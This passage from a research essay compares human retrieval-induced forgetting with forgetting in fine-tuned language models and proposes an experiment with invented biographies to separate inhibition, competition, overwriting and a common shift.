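The full ranking of answers gives more information than whether the right answer comes first. Suppose 100 possible answers remain. A model that never learned the facts should rank the right answers about 50th on average. If a fine-tuned model ranks them third, much of the association has survived. If it ranks them 90th on average, it has kept some information about them, but that information now lowers their rank. An inhibitor would produce this result, as would an association that training has reversed,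 but simple erasure would not.

### Removing a suspected inhibitor

When switching off a component brings back the old, correct answer, the component may have been inhibiting that answer or supporting a rival. Suppose after fine-tuning, the rival's logit is 3 above the average of unrelated answers and the correct answer's is 1 above it. Switching off the component then puts the correct answer ahead by 1. The component was inhibiting the correct answer if that answer's logit rose from 1 to 4, and supporting the rival if the rival's logit fell from 3 to 0. Experimenters therefore need to report both logits, which the attribution scores for unlearned models could not separate.

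When an experiment removes part of a weight update, the minimum control is to remove a random component of equal size. Palit and colleagues used this control when they removed the largest piece of each weight update in OLMo, which made up about 15% of a typical update's squared size. They also tested the edited model on ordinary text. Fine-tuning had raised the loss on that text, and the edit brought it close to its value before fine-tuning, so the edit had not worked by damaging the model in general.

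Experimenters who search thousands of components for the one that restores the most answers need a stronger control than a random component, because the best of thousands will look good by chance. They should choose the component using half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. They should also run the same search on a model that never learned the facts and so has no stored answers to release.

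The number of answers that return after an edit is a poor measure of how much of the cause the edit removed. In the small transformer without feed-forward weights, removing the largest pieces raised recall from 12% to 57% at the low point but removed only about a quarter of the common shift. The shift had left many right answers only slightly behind wrong ones, so undoing part of it was enough to recover them. The same edit can also remove different things at different times. The change it made had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the common shift at the low point, but only 0.22 after 1,200 steps.

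### A fair measure of savings

Hetherington and Seidenberg compared relearning with the learning of new material in the same network. Lee and colleagues, who measured unlearning by activation patching, instead compared unlearned models with one that had never seen the facts. Each comparison has a gap. The old facts may be easier to guess than the new ones, and fine-tuning may have made one model a faster learner than the other. Combining them deals with both problems:

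$$S = (G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}) - (G'_{\text{old}} - G'_{\text{new}})$$

Here $G$ is the fine-tuned model's gain in accuracy after a fixed amount of training, and $G'$ is the gain of the model that never learned the old facts. Neither model has seen the new facts. Suppose the fine-tuned model gains 60 points on the old facts and 20 on the new ones, while the other model gains 25 on the old facts and 20 on the new ones. The fine-tuned model gains 40 points more on the old facts than on the new ones, but 5 of those points come from the old facts being easier, so savings are 35 points.

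Developers of large models rarely have a version that was never trained on the facts. In Lee and colleagues' patching test, leaving out that version barely changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models (a rank correlation of 0.994). But the scores then have no fixed maximum, so they can show which model has forgotten more but not whether either has forgotten completely.

Savings, the faster relearning of old facts, do not distinguish competition from inhibition, because both can leave the association intact. Retraining the model on half of the old facts and testing it on the other half can also check for a shared loss of access. If that is the cause, both halves should recover.

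### Timing the loss

Varying the learning rate, as Luo and colleagues did with their grammar, can distinguish random drift from steady change. Three rates are better than two because they also show whether the pattern holds. But this test cannot distinguish between competition, inhibition and a common shift, because all three predict steady change.

A reversal is more specific evidence, because only a shared loss of access predicts that many old answers will return during training on new facts alone, and that their return will follow the learning of those facts. Experimenters have to keep the number of new facts constant, because the timing of the reversal can depend on it. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, recall of the old facts was lowest when the model had learned 38% of the facts about 500 new people, but with 125 new people the low point came only at 89%. In the version with feed-forward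 weights, halving the learning rate left only a shallow collapse, which an experimenter could mistake for one that had not happened yet.

### Recall and restudy in people

Recall practice makes people forget related words, and rereading mostly does not. The difference is less clear with pictures. Maxcey, Joykutty and Megla (2021), in *Tracking induced forgetting across both strong and weak memory representations*, cite several studies in which seeing some objects again made people forget others of the same kind. They add that people may recognise a picture automatically, in which case seeing it again would involve some retrieval. Williams and Brady (2024), in *Forgetting in long-term memory*, dispute that inhibition explains these picture results.

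Kovacs's 2021 thesis, *Separating Inhibition and Interference in Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, used unrelated word pairs to vary inhibition and competition independently. Both contributed to forgetting, but only the forgetting attributed to inhibition depended on sleep and on part of the prefrontal cortex. Kovacs concludes that inhibition contributes more but cannot explain every case. Experiments on models also need to vary inhibition and competition independently.

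### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning looks like recall practice, because the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised training looks more like restudy, because the model learns from answers that someone else supplies. If recall practice caused more forgetting than restudy in models, as it does in people, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than supervised training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found that it causes less.

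They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning and supervised training used the same prompts. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Because more training usually means more forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the language models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply after training on mathematics.

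The two losses are

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -E_{y\sim\text{data}}\,[\log p(y)], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -E_{y\sim\text{model}}\,[A(y)\log p(y)]$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$, and $A(y)$ is the answer's reward relative to the model's other answers to the same question. They differ in who writes the answers. They also differ in that $A$ is negative for poor answers, so reinforcement learning pushes those down.

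Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences with four methods on the science questions.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model | No |
| SimPO | Others | Yes |
| Supervised training | Others | No |

The two methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, and the other two caused more. Pushing down wrong answers made little difference. GRPO is a test of inhibition because it pushes down wrong answers the model has just produced, much as people are thought to suppress "lemon". It caused no more forgetting than the version without that push. SimPO is a weaker test because its wrong answers came from another model and might never have competed with the right ones.

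Their explanation is that many sets of probabilities can solve a task, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to reach one close to where it started. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to a correct answer in familiar wording, 0.1 to a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, and 0.5 to a wrong answer. Training it only on its own correct answers leads to 0.8 for the familiar wording and 0.2 for the unfamiliar. Supervised training on the unfamiliar wording leads to 0 and 1. The KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old is 0.69 in the first case, the lowest possible for a model that always answers correctly, and 2.30 in the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast, with supervised training averaging its errors over the supplied answers and reinforcement learning averaging them over the model's own.

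Shenfeld and colleagues ran a stricter test on a small network. They trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Its divergence from the original network on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

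In one experiment, supervised training used the correct labels calculated to change the network least, and the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network that had already been through reinforcement learning matched that network's results. *Retaining by Doing* likewise reports less forgetting when supervised training used answers from reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from which answers the model learns, whether or not it produced them itself.

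Training a model on its own answers is not always the best way to preserve what it learned earlier. In one version of their experiment with 20 invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues had the model imitate a copy of itself that could see each fact in its prompt. The model correctly answered 27% to 31% of questions about earlier facts when it trained on its own answers, and 13% when it trained on the copy's. With ordinary supervised training on varied examples, it answered 46% correctly. Differences in how far each method moved the weights may partly explain these gaps.

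### Why the comparison is loose

People in the human experiments recall or reread the same word, but in *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually teach different answers to the same question. This difference seems to explain the paper's result. Having both methods teach the same answers would remove the difference.

Studies of human memory and of fine-tuning also measure different losses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested models on unrelated tasks, which are closer to the baseline words in human experiments than to unpractised words from a practised category, such as "lemon". Reinforcement learning could leave general abilities intact and still impair the answers that compete most closely with a practised one, and these tests would not detect that loss.

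Finally, supervised training is a kind of recall practice for a language model. A closer match to rereading would put the right answer in the prompt and train the model to repeat it. The model would then give competing answers almost no probability, so cross-entropy would hardly push them down. If this training weakened competing answers less than ordinary training did, with equal gains on the right answers, the network would show the human pattern, in which recall practice causes more forgetting of competitors than rereading does. That result still would not require an inhibitory mechanism, since cross-entropy alone could produce it.

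Nor does the result decide between overwriting and a common shift, since either could explain why a larger divergence goes with more forgetting.

### The closest existing studies

No study appears to have run the retrieval-practice design, with both a baseline and independent cues, on a fine-tuned language model. Several similar studies change only the prompt.

Li and Wang, in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, put several related items in a model's prompt and had it elaborate on one of them. Recall of the other items then fell by 11 percentage points in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and by 25 points in one with 72 billion. Asking the model afterwards to list every item by name reversed nearly all of the loss. Keeping the model from attending to its own elaboration made recall somewhat worse, which is hard to explain if the elaboration was simply interfering with recall. Li and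 Wang conclude that the list gave the model a fresh copy of the items while the originals stayed suppressed. But the model's weights never changed, so these results do not show what happens to facts stored in the weights.

*Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) adapted another experiment designed for people, which included a baseline, and found that ChatGPT-3.5 recalled parts of a story less well after it had correctly denied false statements about them. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether longer lists and more associations per item impair a model's recognition. Both studies also tested memory within prompts. Luo and colleagues used fine-tuning in their grammar experiments, but without a baseline.

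### A retrieval-practice experiment for models

The missing experiment could use invented biographies. Suppose a small transformer learns facts about 240 companies, each with eight departments and one head per department. Its training data includes sentences such as "The head of sales at Norvale is Moreau" and "The person born in Ostrel is Moreau". Every person has a different birthplace, so the birthplace can serve as an independent cue for the surname. Each surname is a single token, which makes the logits easy to compare.

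The experimenter picks 120 companies at random and half of the departments in each. These 480 facts are the practised ones, and all the fine-tuning concerns them. The other 480 facts about the same companies are unpractised, like "lemon" after practice on "orange". The 960 facts about the remaining companies are the baseline. Copies of the same model then go through separate kinds of training:

- *New facts.* The model learns a new head for each of the 480 departments. In one version the new names come from the same set as the old ones. In another they come from a reserved set that the model knows only from other people.
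- *Practice.* The model practises the original 480 names. One copy learns them with the ordinary loss, another repeats them from the prompt, and a third learns by reinforcement from its own answers. Training continues until all three have gained equally on the practised facts.
- *Unlearning.* Training penalises the 480 names, once with gradient difference and once with NPO, while a retain term protects the baseline facts.
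- *Refusal.* The model learns to answer "I can't share that" to the 480 questions. One copy learns this with the ordinary loss and another with DPO, which also penalises the original names.

In the unlearning and refusal arms, "practised" means only that the training involved the fact. The experimenter also trains another copy of the model for just as long on unrelated text, to measure how much forgetting any fine-tuning causes. After refusal training, the experimenter could fine-tune on harmless questions and repeat the tests, treating the refusal as the older memory.

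### What to measure

Scoring each answer as right or wrong would hide small changes, as it did in Raaijmakers's simulations. A better score is

$$s = z_{\text{right}} - \bar z_{\text{unrelated}}$$

the right name's logit minus the average logit of names from the same set that have no connection with the company. A single strengthened rival lowers accuracy but leaves $s$ unchanged. Damage to the association lowers $s$, and so does an inhibitor. With $\Delta s$ for the change since before fine-tuning, the forgetting specific to practised companies is

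$$F = \Delta s_{\text{baseline}} - \Delta s_{\text{unpractised}}$$

If $s$ falls from 6 to 5 for baseline facts and from 6 to 3 for unpractised ones, $F$ is 2, the difference between the two drops, and the remaining 1-point drop is general forgetting. Psychologists cannot separate the two in this way, because they cannot test the same untouched memory before and after practice. The experimenter would measure $s$ with both cues throughout training and at three learning rates. They would also measure the right answer's rank when its rivals are excluded, the effect of removing suspected inhibitors, and savings in relearning.

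Measuring savings requires a second model with the same pretraining, but without any facts about the 960 people at the practised companies. Its pretraining text should still mention their surnames in unrelated sentences, so that the names are familiar.

### Keeping the facts comparable

The three kinds of fact must start out equally strong. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that before unlearning, models recalled a fact better if it had strong connections to many others, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, better-connected facts were less likely to survive, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. The paper attributes this to repeated changes in weights that connected facts share, which would be overwriting. Giving every invented person the same number of facts and swapping the companies' roles between runs would keep such differences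 from determining the result.

Facts need to be sorted by strength using a measurement separate from the one used to test them. Maxcey and colleagues sorted pictures by how well people remembered them as baseline items, then compared those same scores with scores for related pictures. Practice on other pictures seemed to harm memory for strong pictures most and to improve memory for weak ones. But a picture that scored badly by chance as a baseline item would look improved in any other role. When they tested the three groups of pictures on new people, the scores differed little (0.75, 0.77 and 0.79), so much of the pattern may be due to chance. In a model, one set of prompts can sort the facts and another can test them.

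The experimenter should also record how far each kind of training moves the model's weights and outputs. Otherwise, one kind may seem to cause more forgetting only because it changed the model more.

### Results that would count against each account

Competition would not fully explain the forgetting if $s$ fell for the unpractised facts and the right names still ranked poorly with the rivals excluded. Forgetting with the birthplace cue would strengthen that conclusion, provided the earlier check showed little transfer between the cues. Competition would also fail to explain the results of the practice arm if the three copies gained equally on the practised names but differed clearly in what they forgot.

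Large savings would be evidence against complete overwriting, but would be compatible with partial damage. It would be stronger evidence if the model gave right answers again without any retraining, for instance after removing a component chosen using other facts. Overwriting also predicts that $s$ will fall and stay down in the new-facts arm, whichever set the new names come from.

A shared loss of access should also lower accuracy on the baseline companies. The fall should be sudden when the new names come from the reserved set, and small or absent when they come from the same set as the old ones. The right names should still rank high within their own set. If baseline accuracy did not fall while accuracy on the unpractised facts did, a shift common to all old facts could not be the cause. The ranks are more informative than $s$ here, because a common shift can also lower $s$: normalization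 shrinks the part of each representation that distinguishes one fact from another.

The unlearning arm is the hardest test for inhibition, because training with a penalty is the most likely to produce an inhibitor. The inhibition account would lose much of its support if penalised names never ranked lower than in the model that had not learned them, and if removing any single component restored no more of them than removing its controls did. Even then, a network could inhibit an answer through thousands of slight adjustments, as DPO seems to do with toxic words, and removing one component at a time would miss them. Returning whole groups of weights to their earlier values would catch more of these adjustments, but it would also undo overwriting. The experimenter would therefore have to show that the changes to those weights had lowered the right answer's logit, and that the weights had not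 held the association themselves.
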